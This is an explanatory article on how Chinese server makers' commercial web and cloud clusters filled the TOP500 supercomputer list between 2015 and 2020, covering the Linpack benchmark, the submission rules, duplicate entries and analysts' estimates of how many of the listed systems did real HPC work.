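# Chinese commercial clusters on the TOP500 supercomputer list, 2016–2020

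## How a computer gets onto the TOP500 list

The TOP500 lists the 500 fastest computers whose owners or makers have submitted a result on a common benchmark. A small group of computer scientists in the United States and Germany has published it every June and November since 1993. A country can have the most systems on the list without leading in supercomputing. In June 2018, according to the trade publication The Next Platform, China had 206 systems and the United States had 124, but many of both countries' entries were commercial clusters, which are groups of networked servers that internet, cloud or telecom companies ran mainly for their ordinary business. Few of these machines did any high-performance computing (HPC), the use of large parallel computers for simulation, modelling and similar technical work. They could enter because of what the benchmark tests and because the organisers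 ask little about a machine's daily use.

### What the benchmark measures

TOP500 ranks computers by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that times the solution of a very large dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, in which hardly any coefficients are zero. HPL generates a random n-by-n matrix, factors it into two triangular matrices (LU factorisation), swapping rows along the way to keep rounding errors small (partial pivoting), and then solves for the unknowns. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require a method that takes 2/3 n³ additions and multiplications, plus smaller terms, all in 64-bit arithmetic. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, by the list's founders, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), explains that the operation count comes from this formula, not from measurement, and is divided by the elapsed time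 to give the speed. The rules therefore forbid faster algorithms such as Strassen's method of multiplying matrices, which perform fewer operations than the formula counts and would overstate a machine's speed.

The submitter may choose n, and larger is usually better. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises filling about 80% of the machine's memory. A system's rank depends on its Rmax, the best speed it reaches. Rpeak is its theoretical maximum speed. For example, an Intel Itanium 2 chip at 1.5 GHz completes four operations per cycle, so its Rpeak is 6 billion operations per second. TOP500 (2018) calculates Rpeak from a processor's advertised clock rate, although some processors can run faster. The supercomputing practitioner Lockwood calls Rpeak poorly defined because it depends on how the person running the benchmark interprets a chip's maximum.

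The TOP500 entry *Internet Company A R1*, for example, describes a 2017 Lenovo cluster with 34,560 processor cores and ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet. It lists an Rmax of 0.75 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousand trillion operations per second) and an n of 3,718,080. A matrix of that size takes up about 111 terabytes, or 3.2 gigabytes per core. Solving it takes some 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a little under 13 hours at 0.75 petaflop/s.

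During those hours the servers must constantly exchange pieces of the matrix, and here one would expect a web company's equipment to fail. Its interconnect, the network joining the servers, is usually Ethernet, which responds more slowly than the InfiniBand networks common in scientific machines. The benchmark is forgiving on this point because arithmetic grows with n³ and the volume of data to exchange only with n². In the model in Netlib's *HPL Scalability Analysis*, the share of its potential that a given cluster achieves has the form

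E = 1 / (1 + a/n + b/n²)

where a grows with the time needed to send one number and b with the delay before each message starts. Doubling n halves the first penalty and quarters the second. A cluster with plenty of memory can thus hide much of a slow network behind a large problem.

Clusters with slower networks tend to reach a smaller share of their theoretical peak performance (Rpeak) on the Linpack benchmark. In the TOP500 records for June 2011, an IBM cluster at an American geoscience firm reached 82% of its Rpeak over InfiniBand, while an IBM cluster at a Chinese internet company reached 56% over Gigabit Ethernet. An Inspur cluster from 2017 also reached 56%, or 1.04 of 1.86 petaflop/s by the TOP500 figures, over the newer 10-gigabit Ethernet. One Beijing site had three Sugon clusters from 2015. According to TOP500, the two with 10-gigabit Ethernet reached about 62% of peak. The third,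 which had Gigabit Ethernet and five times as many cores, reached 18% and had the lowest measured performance (Rmax) of the three.

Strohmaier and colleagues count among Linpack's merits its tendency to lower the ranking of loosely connected machines. However, a company that owns tens of thousands of servers can lose half of their theoretical speed and still clear the entry threshold, the Rmax of the system in 500th place. The benchmark also doesn't test much else that distinguishes a scientific machine. By the founders' own account, it stresses processor speed first and the network second, and it is very insensitive to memory speed.

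### Submitting a system

Entry is voluntary, and TOP500's call for participation does not restrict who may submit. The submitter, often the vendor, opens an account on the list's website and reports the computer's manufacturer and type, the customer's name and location, the year of installation, the field of application, the processors and the memory. Results from the HPL benchmark go to Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, who introduced it. For the November 2026 edition, submissions closed on 24 October and the system had to be in place by 1 November. Submitters affirm that their information is correct to the best of their knowledge.

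The organisers then compare different sources of information and draw a random sample of the 500 systems. The submitter of each sampled system must put the organisers in direct contact with the site. The sample gives a fair idea of the list's overall quality but does not cover most entries. The organisers also reserve the right to verify any result and to remove any system, with or without a reason.

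Many sites are listed without the customer's name. The form has a field for the full name, but the organisers accept a description instead, sometimes with a letter to distinguish one customer from another, such as "Internet Service (B)", or "Service Provider T" on the November 2011 list. The TOP500 site page *Internet Company (Y)* gives the city as Beijing and the segment as "Industry", but has no web address. In *Distortions, Trends and Quirks in the June 2018 TOP500 List*, the consultant Jones (2018) counted 283 anonymous entries out of 500, of which perhaps 238 belonged to cloud, IT-service or web-hosting companies. The form also has a question about applications, but it doesn't help classify these entries because 97% of the systems on that list had no application area specified.

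One argument for anonymity is that few industrial users would take part without it. The organisers also know more about the unnamed systems than readers do. Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's founders, said at a press briefing in June 2018 that his group knew "reasonably well" who was using them. The journalist Trader (2018) reports in *HPC Under the Covers* that it was harder to verify that a machine had the configuration its submitter described, and that hundreds of site visits under non-disclosure agreements were out of the question.

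A system that nobody resubmits stays on the list with its old result and drops in rank as faster machines arrive. Internet Company A R1 ranked 346th in November 2017 and 470th in June 2018, with the same Rmax. An Inspur cluster at "Internet Service A", listed by TOP500 as *Inspur SA5212M4, Xeon E5-2682v4 16C 2.5GHz, 10G Ethernet*, fell from 241st to 342nd over the same six months. Systems can drop quickly. The Next Platform put the entry threshold at 432 teraflop/s in June 2017 and 548 teraflop/s that November. The organisers ask people to report entries that are no longer valid, so a dismantled cluster may well stay listed until someone reports it or the threshold exceeds its result. A vendor with many machines near the bottom has to submit new ones for almost every edition to keep the same number of places.

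### Slices and copies

One large installation may appear on the list as several systems. The call for participation contains no rule against this, and Trader, who described vendors dividing large deployments to get more places, knew of no rule they had broken. However, some submitters had apparently entered small pieces to raise their count and later merged them into a bigger system to keep it from dropping off the list, so the organisers now require configurations to stay frozen.

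A large data centre can be divided into many TOP500 entries. The Next Platform gave the example of a Lenovo cluster that ranked 105th in June 2018, reaching 1.65 petaflop/s with 1,440 standard two-processor servers. A site with 100,000 such servers, which the publication considered a realistic size for the largest web companies, could in principle supply 69 entries like it. Something similar seems to have happened in November 2017, when 19 Inspur clusters joined the list together, all using 25-gigabit Ethernet, a type of network new to the list. ServeTheHome's *Why 25GbE Now Claims 19 spots in the Top500 List* noted that some had nearly identical specifications and reported talk at a conference that web providers had run Linpack on them just to fill the list.

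A system's listed result may also come from measurements on other machines. In its general description of the table, TOP500 acknowledges that in a few cases the organisers interpolated between two measured system sizes or scaled a result by clock speed, and that where they received no data they used the figure for the next smaller system measured. Jones found 124 entries in June 2018 that were identical copies of others, and explained that a vendor that has sold N machines of one design runs HPL once and submits N entries. Lenovo accounted for 56 of the copies. Without the copies, the list shrinks to 376 systems and Lenovo falls from first to second among vendors, just behind the American firm HPE.

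The copied figures are probably not far wrong. Lockwood reports that on networks of the kind he has worked with, HPL speed rises in proportion to the number of servers, so one can predict a machine's score from the scores of similar machines. But a copied figure is not evidence that the second machine ever worked as a single computer. Jones did not mind copying when readers use the list to track vendors' market shares, and even thought it necessary for that purpose. He objected to it when they use the list to follow the adoption of technologies or how computing sites are faring.

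### The eligibility rules

The TOP500 list aims to rank "general purpose systems that are in common use for high end applications", according to its call for participation. Such a system must be able to solve a range of scientific problems. The organisers disqualify any machine designed only for the Linpack problem, built mainly to achieve a high ranking, or assembled just to run the benchmark. They expect a system to persist and remain available for an extended period.

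A commercial cluster easily meets these conditions. Its standard processors can run scientific code, it exists for some purpose other than the list, and it will still be there next year. Only the phrase about "common use for high end applications" could support a stricter reading, under which the organisers would consider what a machine is actually used for. The list included more than 200 web, cloud and IT-service systems in 2018, which suggests that the organisers required a system to be capable of scientific work but not to do any.

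Another rule limits systems at a vendor's own sites to 5% of the total performance of all that vendor's installed systems, with rounding in the vendor's favour. This prevents a vendor from filling the list with machines on its own premises, but it does not limit clusters the vendor has sold to internet companies.

### Lenovo, Inspur and Sugon

Three Chinese server makers used these rules to their advantage. In 2014 Lenovo bought IBM's business in x86 servers (those with Intel-compatible processors), which it expected would make it the third-largest company in that market (Lenovo, 2014). By November 2015 it had 25 systems on the list, up from three in the previous edition, though some former IBM systems now carried both companies' names, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2015). Inspur, which had built Tianhe-2, once the world's fastest computer, went from 20 systems to 56 in the six months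 to November 2017, according to Xinhua's *China dominates list of world's top supercomputers again* (2017).

Sugon moved first. It had supplied research centres such as the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, and its count of systems on the list rose from five in mid-2015 to 49 that November. Dongarra said most of the new Chinese submissions came from Sugon, in an email quoted in China Daily's *Tianhe-2 retains world's most powerful supercomputer* (2015). Nearly all of Sugon's additions were at telecom and internet companies. In the view of The Next Platform (2015), Sugon had "convinced" these customers to run Linpack to draw attention to its business.

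A vendor that gets the most systems onto the list can claim to lead the market. When Lenovo (2018) announced that it had 117 of the 500 systems, it called itself the world's largest provider of TOP500 supercomputers, a goal it had set the year before. This ranking was by number of systems, so a web cluster in 450th place counted as much as the fastest machine in the world. Five years later, Lenovo was still advertising its lead, with 168 systems, in TOP500's *Spoiler Alert*.

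### The practice before 2015

American vendors had been submitting such machines for years. TOP500's *Highlights* (2007) counted 270 systems with Gigabit Ethernet in November 2007, more than half the list. By June 2007, Hewlett-Packard (HP) had already overtaken IBM in number of systems, while IBM remained clearly ahead in total performance, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2007). Trader traced runs of duplicate entries back to at least 2010, but the November 2008 TOP500 list has four identical HP clusters in places 101 to 104, all at Weta Digital, a film-effects company in New Zealand.

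The pattern was well established by June 2011. Places 201 to 300 alone include eight HP clusters at an American "Web Company (F)", four at a logistics firm and four identical IBM machines at an American bank. There are similar entries for a financial institution in Britain and service providers in Japan, and fifteen IBM clusters, twelve of them identical, at "Internet Service (B)" in China. The same hundred places contain seven identical InfiniBand machines at an American geoscience company, whose work was very likely real HPC, so a duplicate entry does not by itself show that a machine was a web server.

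Gilad Shainer, then a senior marketing manager at the network maker Mellanox, had put the non-HPC share of the list at around 40% in 2007, a figure he repeated in The Next Platform's *The TOP500 is Dead, Long Live The TOP500*. He had an interest in the matter, since Mellanox was the leading supplier of InfiniBand and each Ethernet cluster on the list made InfiniBand look less dominant. The 2011 records nonetheless support his general picture. He also observed that the share fell to 30% in 2015, after IBM had sold its x86 servers to Lenovo. Trader dates the return of the practice to about a year after the sale, with Lenovo and other vendors now submitting the systems.

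## China's system count on the lists from 2015 to 2026

China had 37 systems on the TOP500 in June 2015, 227 in November 2018 and 18 in November 2026. The table compares these system counts, which don't reflect machine size, with those of the United States. It also gives each country's performance share, which is its part of the summed Rmax of all 500 systems. The figures up to 2020 come from TOP500 summaries and press releases, those for November 2021 from insideHPC's *TOP500* (2021), and those for June 2026 from the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

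| List | China, systems | US, systems | China, performance share | US, performance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 37 | 233 | – | – |
| November 2015 | 109 | 199 | – | – |
| June 2016 | 167 | 165 | – | – |
| November 2016 | 171 | 171 | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| June 2017 | 160 | 169 | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| November 2017 | 202 | 143 | 35.4% | 29.6% |
| June 2018 | 206 | 124 | 29.1% | 38.2% |
| November 2018 | 227 | 109 | 31% | 38% |
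| June 2019 | 219 | 116 | 29.9% | 38.4% |
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| June 2020 | 226 | 114 | 25.3% | 28.9% |
| November 2020 | 212 | 113 | 23.2% | 27.5% |
| November 2021 | 173 | 150 | – | – |
| June 2025 | 47 | 175 | – | – |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 | – | – |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 | – | – |

For the first three lists, TOP500 ranked countries by performance but gave no percentages. It placed China second in June 2015 and first in June 2016. The 2020 shares are the published petaflop/s totals divided by the list's total.

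The system counts on TOP500's pages differ by one or two. Its summary for June 2017 gives China both 159 and 160 systems. The November 2019 press release, TOP500 (2019), lists 227 Chinese and 118 American systems, while the percentages in TOP500's other summary of that list work out to 228 and 117. Late corrections may explain some of these differences. For example, the organisers removed a Japanese machine, Shoubu system B, from the June 2019 list after publication, when they learned that it had gone out of service in March.

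### The vendors behind the increase

Most of the increase came in three editions, with gains of 72 systems in November 2015, 58 in June 2016 and 42 in November 2017. Each time, at least one of the three Chinese server makers had entered a large batch of clusters.

According to The Next Platform (2015), Sugon gained about 45 systems in November 2015, Lenovo gained 22, and Inspur gained 14, rising from one to 15. These gains total 81, more than China's overall gain of 72. Some older Chinese systems probably dropped off the list, and some of Lenovo's additions may have been relabelled IBM machines. Most of Sugon's new entries were near the bottom of the list, and many had adjacent ranks and very similar designs.

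The publication called such entries "a great way to flood the list, whether inadvertently or not". It names no customer or Sugon employee as its source for the claim that Sugon had persuaded web companies to run the benchmark, but the claim fits the speed of the change. About 45 benchmark runs in a few months, many on clusters that customers already had, are more plausible than 45 new supercomputer projects.

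In June 2016 China passed the United States by 167 systems to 165, the first time since the list began that the US did not have the most. Lenovo's count rose from 25 to 84. TOP500 credited China's lead to "a surge in industrial and research installations" over the previous few years and to the country's two largest machines. The Next Platform had also expected the balance to shift away from China in 2016, because several American and European centres were waiting for new Intel chips.

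Inspur accounted for most of the third jump. According to TOP500's figures for November 2017, it gained 36 systems and Sugon gained seven, while Lenovo lost seven. Feldman (2017) noted in *China Pulls Ahead of U.S. in Latest TOP500 List* that every other top vendor lost performance share in that edition.

Much of Lenovo's later growth took place outside China. The company's total rose from 81 systems in November 2017 to 119 in June 2018, according to TOP500, but China's count rose by only four. Strohmaier (2018), in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, called Lenovo the first Chinese manufacturer to sell many systems abroad, and counted 20 of its systems in China, 21 in the United States and 23 elsewhere. The sum of 64 is well short of Lenovo's total, so these figures probably cover only systems new to the list.

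The gap was wider a year later, in June 2019, when Lenovo had 173 systems. VentureBeat put only 74 of them in China, along with 71 from Inspur and 63 from Sugon. The three companies supplied 208 of China's 219 systems, and Lenovo had another 99 in other countries, some of which raised the American count. By June 2020 Lenovo had 180 systems, Sugon 68 and Inspur 64, according to TOP500 (2020). Together they had 312, while China had 226 from all vendors, so using vendor totals to count China's systems would overstate the number by at least 86.

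### Three suspiciously round results

Some of the individual entries from these years look calculated rather than measured. TOP500 lists three Lenovo clusters from 2016 under one anonymous Chinese customer, all with 10-gigabit Ethernet:

| Processor cores | Rmax (gigaflop/s) | Rpeak (gigaflop/s) | Rmax as a share of Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,840 | 445,286 | 742,144 | 60% |
| 48,000 | 399,360 | 998,400 | 40% |
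| 24,960 | 335,263 | 459,264 | 73% |

Rmax should come from a timed run, but all three values here are whole percentages of the peak, rounded to the nearest gigaflop/s. One cluster has a peak of 742,144 gigaflop/s, for example, and its Rmax is 60% of that, or 445,286.4 before rounding. One percent of its peak is about 7,400 gigaflop/s, so a real measurement would be this close to a whole percentage only about once in 7,400 runs. It is practically impossible for this to happen by chance on all three clusters.

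Judging by the arithmetic, somebody probably multiplied each peak by an assumed efficiency. The assumed efficiencies may have come from real runs on smaller clusters of the same design, which would make the results rough but honest estimates. The results don't look like the estimates that the organisers occasionally make, since interpolation or scaling by clock speed would rarely give a whole percentage. Not every anonymous Lenovo entry shows the pattern. A 2015 cluster that TOP500 lists under "Service Provider (S)" has a result of 468,800 gigaflop/s against a peak of 1,152,000, or 40.69%.

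The efficiency figure chosen for a machine near the bottom of the list can determine whether it qualifies. The smallest of the three clusters can only have entered in June 2016, because its score was already too low for the next edition. The entry threshold that June was 285.9 teraflop/s, which the cluster could reach only by achieving 62.3% of its peak. At the 60% credited to the first cluster, it would have scored about 276 teraflop/s and missed the list. A higher efficiency is possible for this cluster, since it used a different server model and processor, but Inspur and Sugon clusters on the same type of network reached only 56% to 62%.

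### Why count and performance diverge

In November 2017 China led the list in both system count and total performance. Its 202 systems supplied about 299 petaflop/s, or 35.4% of the list's 845 petaflop/s. Two government machines, Sunway TaihuLight at 93.0 petaflop/s and Tianhe-2 at 33.9, accounted for 42% of China's total. The other 200 Chinese systems averaged 0.86 petaflop/s, about half the average for the whole list.

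Six months later the United States had lost another 19 systems but regained the lead in performance. Its total rose from about 250 to about 466 petaflop/s, with nearly all of the gain coming from two new machines at national laboratories, Summit (122.3) and Sierra (71.6). On the same list, by Strohmaier's count, Inspur's 68 systems totaled 73 petaflop/s, while IBM's 18 totaled 239. He wrote on another slide that system counts are "focused on the low end".

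In November 2019, 218 of China's 227 systems ranked below 100th place, where they held more than half of the 400 places. Among the 100 fastest machines, HPCwire (2019), a trade publication, counted 39 American systems with 49.7% of the group's performance and nine Chinese ones with 17.5%. TaihuLight and the upgraded Tianhe-2A provided 154 of the nine Chinese systems' 176 petaflop/s. HPCwire considered the top 100 a better guide to leading supercomputers than the full list because it filtered out web companies' machines.

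Performance share also has a weakness, because a single new machine can shift every country's figure. In June 2020 Japan's Fugaku entered with 415.5 petaflop/s, close to a fifth of the list's total performance. China's share fell from 31.9% to about 25% and the American share from 37.8% to about 29%, although both countries had more petaflop/s than before. That November, TOP500 (2020) listed Japan's 34 systems at a combined 593.7 petaflop/s and China's 212 at 564.0.

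### Whose places China took

The list always has 500 places, so when one country gains places, others must lose them. When China gained 72 in November 2015, the United States and Europe each lost 34, with Europe falling from 141 to 107, according to TOP500. The United States lost another 34 in June 2016. When China gained 42 in November 2017, the United States lost 26 and Europe lost about a dozen.

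A machine that leaves the list in this way may still be running at full speed. The last system on the November 2017 list had ranked 370th in June, so at least 130 systems had dropped out within six months. Headlines that autumn about a record low number of American supercomputers were correct, but the country's listed computing power had hardly changed. The American share was 33.5% of the list's 749 petaflop/s in June and 29.6% of 845 in November, or about 250 petaflop/s both times. The United States had lost entries from the bottom of the list, where 26 machines together can't have contributed more than 14 petaflop/s.

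### How the clusters dropped off

The same mechanism later worked against China. The "Service Provider (S)" cluster of 468.8 teraflop/s entered in June 2016 in 255th place, well above the threshold. It ranked 350th that November and 454th in June 2017, then dropped off the list in November 2017, when the threshold reached 548 teraflop/s. The three clusters with round ratios stayed on the list for even less time. One fell below the threshold in each of November 2016 (349.3 teraflop/s), June 2017 (432.2) and November 2017 (548).

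How long an unchanged cluster can stay depends on its lead over the threshold and on how fast the threshold rises. If a cluster scores R when the threshold is T, and the threshold grows by a fraction g each year, the cluster has

t = ln(R/T) / ln(1 + g)

years left. From June 2015 to November 2017 the threshold rose from 165 to 548 teraflop/s, or about 64% a year, so even a cluster with twice the required speed lasted only some 17 months. The vendors kept China's count above 200 by replacing their entries constantly. TOP500's summary for November 2018 shows the pace: the last system had ranked 341st six months before, which means that at least 159 new or improved results had gone in above it.

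This replacement slowed in 2020. The June list had 51 new systems, a record low, and the November list had even fewer. The system ranked last in November had been 463rd in June. ServeTheHome found that Ethernet's share of the new systems fell from 53% in June to 27% in November, with an especially steep drop in the 10- and 25-gigabit types that the web companies' clusters had used. China's count fell by 14 between the two lists.

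China's system count kept falling as Chinese submissions largely stopped. insideHPC reported that it fell from 186 to 173 during the second half of 2021, while the US count rose from 123 to 150. China still had the most systems, with a 35% share according to NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering.

Most of the old clusters took several more years to drop off the list because the entry threshold was now rising slowly, by about 14% a year, from 1.32 petaflop/s in November 2020 to 2.857 in November 2026. At that rate, a cluster with twice the required speed stays on the list for more than five years. China's systems of November 2020, excluding the two largest, averaged 1.95 petaflop/s, enough for a typical one to stay about three years.

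In November 2019, a machine needed 2.57 petaflop/s to rank in the top 100, and only nine Chinese systems were that fast. Six years later, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), a machine needed that speed to make the list at all. Only about nine of the 227 Chinese systems at the 2019 peak were therefore fast enough to remain without an upgrade, so most of the 30 that China had in June 2026 must have joined later.

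Two such latecomers, in 147th and 148th place in TOP500's records for June 2021, are Lenovo clusters at "Service Provider K" and "Financial Services P" in China. Each has about 94,000 cores, 10-gigabit Ethernet and a score of 2.87 petaflop/s. Central South University's system, one place above them, reached 2.89 petaflop/s with 49,056 faster cores and InfiniBand. The two Lenovo clusters are half a percent above the November 2026 threshold. Unless somebody replaces or upgrades them, the next small rise in the threshold will remove them from the list.

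The United States, Japan and Germany all gained systems as China's count fell. Between November 2020 and June 2026, China lost 182 systems and the United States gained 49. Japan went from 34 systems to 44, and Germany, which had 16 in June 2020, reached 41. The American total of 163 in November 2026 is still slightly below the 169 of June 2017, before Inspur's large batch arrived. LineShine, one of China's few remaining systems, entered the list in first place in June 2026. TOP500 lists it at 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 1,000 petaflop/s), almost four times the combined speed of all 212 Chinese systems in November 2020.

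## Analysts' attempts to separate HPC systems from commercial clusters

Counting systems gives a weather centre's machine and a web company's cluster equal weight. The TOP500 records seldom give a system's application, so analysts had to infer how many Chinese entries were used for HPC from each system's customer, network and processors. The main attempts estimated that 67% of Chinese entries on the November 2016 list and 86% on the June 2018 list were not HPC systems.

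### China's entries in November 2016

In *Putting the Rise of Chinese Supercomputing in Perspective*, an article on the TOP500 website, Feldman (2017) sorted China's 171 systems by customer and hardware. He counted 114 generic clusters with x86 processors and Ethernet at internet companies, cloud providers, telecom firms and electricity companies. About 25 more systems were at unnamed government sites, which left about 32 for all other users, including a few companies, mainly in finance. Feldman concluded that most of the Chinese systems were "probably not being used to run HPC workloads".

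Feldman was right to write "probably", because two groups are hard to classify. An unnamed government site might run a weather model or a tax database. A couple of dozen of the generic clusters had Nvidia GPUs, which speed up both scientific computing and the training of neural networks, and Feldman took these as a sign of some sort of HPC work. About 90 of the 171 systems (53%) were commercial clusters if both groups are counted as HPC, and about 139 (81%) if neither is.

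Feldman also found that the median Chinese system ranked 316th and the median American system 227th. China's machines were therefore typically smaller, but their rank does not show what they were used for, since many university computers are also in the lower half of the list.

A year later, the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, repeated Feldman's figure of 114 and the word "probably" in *China's Progress in Supercomputers* (2018), but left out the clusters with GPUs. The report cited Feldman, so it doesn't independently confirm his count. The board's own comparison showed that between 2010 and 2016 China's share of the whole list rose from 8% to 34%, but its share of the 100 fastest machines rose only from 5% to 8%.

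Feldman supported his reading with a remark by Liu Jun, the head of Inspur's HPC business, in Xinhua's *Is China becoming supercomputing power* (2016), which China Daily carried that November. Liu said that American supercomputers mostly served government laboratories and academic research, but admitted that "many of our supercomputers are just Internet data centers", which Americans would not consider supercomputers. He warned that the gap with the United States would widen if China were "blindly optimistic" about the numbers.

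Liu gave no figure, and he had a reason to play down the count, because he was calling for more investment in computers for universities and research institutes, which Inspur could have supplied. But he was in a good position to know, since Inspur sold such clusters. TOP500's *Inspur TS10000 HPC Server, Xeon E5-2650v3 10C 2GHz, 10G Ethernet* describes one of them, a 20,000-core machine at "Internet Service (B)" that entered the list in November 2015 and had dropped off by the time Liu spoke. A year later, when Inspur's new entries had helped China overtake the United States, he told Xinhua that the lead in system count did not mean much because American companies still controlled the core technologies, such as processors.

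### A network supplier's counts

Gilad Shainer, by then Mellanox's vice president of marketing, had been sorting the whole list for a decade. The table gives his results for June 2017, from The Next Platform (2017), and for June 2018, from a later article in The Next Platform. The other two rows come from Mellanox's slides *TOP500 Supercomputers, November 2017* (2017) and *TOP500 Supercomputers, June 2019* (2019). The slides give the number of InfiniBand systems and their share of all HPC systems. Dividing the number by the share gives the approximate total of HPC systems.

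| List | HPC systems | Non-HPC systems | InfiniBand, share of all systems | InfiniBand, share of HPC systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 290 | 210 | 36% | 62% |
| November 2017 | about 273 | about 227 | 33% | 60% |
| June 2018 | 253 | 247 | 28% | 55% |
| June 2019 | about 230 | about 270 | 25% | 55% |

The non-HPC share thus grew from 42% to about 54% in two years. It was higher still among new entries. Shainer classed only 40 of the 105 systems that joined in June 2017 as HPC. For November 2017, he found 38 new HPC systems on a list with at least 130 new or improved results. He wrote in The Next Platform that Inspur's 19 clusters that month were all installed at one Chinese internet company.

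For June 2018 Shainer also broke down the HPC systems by country. Subtracting them from each country's system count gives the number of non-HPC entries:

| Country | All systems | HPC systems | Non-HPC systems | Non-HPC share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 206 | 29 | 177 | 86% |
| United States | 124 | 85 | 39 | 31% |
| All others | 170 | 139 | 31 | 18% |
| Total | 500 | 253 | 247 | 49% |

China accounted for 72% of the non-HPC systems and the United States for 16%. The United States had almost three times as many HPC systems as China, and Japan, with 35, also had more than China. Strohmaier put Japan's share of the whole list at about 7%, or about 35 systems, so Shainer must have counted nearly every Japanese entry as HPC.

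### Use or network?

Removing the non-HPC systems from the June 2017 list raised the share of Mellanox's own InfiniBand from 36% to 62%, so it matters whether Shainer classified the machines by their use or, in effect, by their interconnect.

Shainer's classification closely follows the type of network each system uses. In June 2017, the list had 179 systems with Mellanox InfiniBand, and his HPC group included all of them. Among these was apparently a Facebook cluster in 31st place, which The Next Platform considered a deep-learning machine and not an HPC system in the usual sense. In June 2019, Mellanox stated that its 170 Ethernet systems were 63% of all Ethernet systems on the list, which implies a total of about 270. Its other figures imply about the same number of non-HPC systems.

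Sorting systems by interconnect has some basis, since scientific centres tend to buy InfiniBand and web companies tend to buy Ethernet. But a web company's InfiniBand cluster for training neural networks counted as HPC, while a similar cluster with Ethernet probably didn't. InfiniBand's high share of "HPC systems" is therefore partly a product of the method.

Mellanox had better information than most outsiders because it also sold network cards and switches to the internet companies. The Next Platform reported that 76 systems in June 2018 used Ethernet at 25 gigabits or more, all with Mellanox cards, and that only one of them ran HPC applications. The rest were parts of large internet and cloud data centres, along with a few clusters at software firms. This is the strongest evidence in Shainer's series, since a network supplier would usually know who the customer was, even if the TOP500 page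 listed the customer only as "Internet Company".

The evidence covers only some of the entries, though. In November 2017 Mellanox had supplied 28 Ethernet systems on the list, about one in eight of those Shainer classed as non-HPC. In June 2018 it had supplied 75 of 247. It did not supply more than half until June 2019. For the remaining clusters, mostly with slower Ethernet, Shainer presumably relied on the customer's description and his general knowledge of the market. His articles give totals without naming individual systems, so readers can't check each decision.

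The commercial interest was also less simple than it looks. Even among the systems Shainer accepted as HPC, InfiniBand's share fell from 62% to 55% within a year, a result that a marketing department would be unlikely to invent. By 2019 Mellanox was also using the commercial clusters in its own advertising. On one slide, it promoted both its connection of 59% of all 500 systems, most of them by Ethernet, and InfiniBand's 55% share of the HPC systems alone.

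Shainer was wrong, or at least premature, in reporting the end of China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers. He wrote in The Next Platform that internet and cloud companies' clusters also made up most of that list, and that its compilers had therefore announced that the October 2017 edition would be the last. But a Chinese computing society had been publishing a top 100 for several years by the time insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* appeared in 2025. The compilers may have changed their minds.

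### How well the counts agree

Unlike Shainer, Feldman did not sell network cards, so his count is a useful check on Shainer's. Feldman used an earlier list, and China gained 35 systems between the two lists. If that net gain consisted entirely of commercial clusters, his count of 114 would have grown to 149 by June 2018, or about 174 with the unnamed government sites included, which is close to Shainer's 177. That would leave about 32 other systems by Feldman's count and 29 by Shainer's.

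The two counts therefore agree well if the government sites did no HPC, and differ by 28 systems if they all did. They agree less well on clusters with GPUs. Feldman thought a couple of dozen generic clusters with GPUs did some kind of HPC work. If those clusters, or similar ones, were still on the list in June 2018, Shainer's 29 HPC systems could have included only a few of them, because the 29 also included China's research machines. Shainer may have classed most of the GPU clusters as non-HPC because they used Ethernet.

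Both men also treated Ethernet as a sign of a commercial cluster, so they could have made the same mistakes. The consultant Jones used the customer descriptions instead and counted perhaps 238 cloud, IT-service and web-hosting systems on the June 2018 list, against Shainer's 247. Because the two methods gave such close totals, about half the list very likely belonged to companies of this type. It is less certain how the companies used their clusters, because none of the three analysts saw the workloads, and an internet company may well have used part of a cluster for machine learning or engineering. But China's HPC systems could have outnumbered America's 85 in June 2018 only if Shainer had misjudged at least 57 of the 177 Chinese machines he excluded and none of the American ones.

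### The charge of "list stuffing"

The critics mainly complained that commercial clusters took places from scientific machines. The Next Platform wrote in November 2017 that telecom companies and service providers had knocked "a whole bunch of real HPC machines" off the list, including some with GPUs. It believed that the newcomers mostly ran virtual networks. Shainer counted 247 smaller HPC systems that would have made the June 2018 list if the organisers had admitted only HPC systems. Researchers who used the list to study the HPC market could no longer see the displaced machines on it. The Next Platform thought that a list with those machines restored would have shown HPC capacity growing more slowly than it should.

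In June 2018, Trader used the phrase "list stuffing" for duplicate entries and for large installations that vendors had divided up. The technology site ServeTheHome later used it more broadly, for running Linpack on any web-hosting cluster. Its staff examined only the systems new to each list and looked for slow or mid-speed Ethernet, a lack of GPUs, and processors too old for a new supercomputer.

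ServeTheHome's *Top500 November 2018 Our New Systems Analysis and What Must Stop* (2018) reports that 110 of the 153 new systems used Ethernet. Lenovo supplied 69 of the new systems, 52 of which looked like hosting or similar clusters. One new Sugon entry, at a Chinese internet company, used a processor type about five years old, so Sugon had probably persuaded the company to test a cluster it already owned. The site asked the organisers to stop accepting clusters that were clearly used for work other than HPC.

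ServeTheHome's *Top500 June 2019 Our New Systems Analysis* (2019) counted 94 new systems, of which 71 used Ethernet, 13 InfiniBand and 10 Intel's Omni-Path. Half of the 94 came from Lenovo, including all 31 that used 40-gigabit Ethernet. Those 31 all had the same model of Intel processor from 2016. "Let us just call this what it is, list stuffing," the site wrote, and it accused Lenovo of doing this systematically "to garner headlines".

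The old processors are suggestive but not conclusive, because the site itself had reported that Intel was still selling chips of that generation in 2018, so some of the clusters may have been fairly new. The uniformity makes the case convincing, since thirty-one separate research centres are unlikely to have chosen the same three-year-old processor and the same network in the same half-year.

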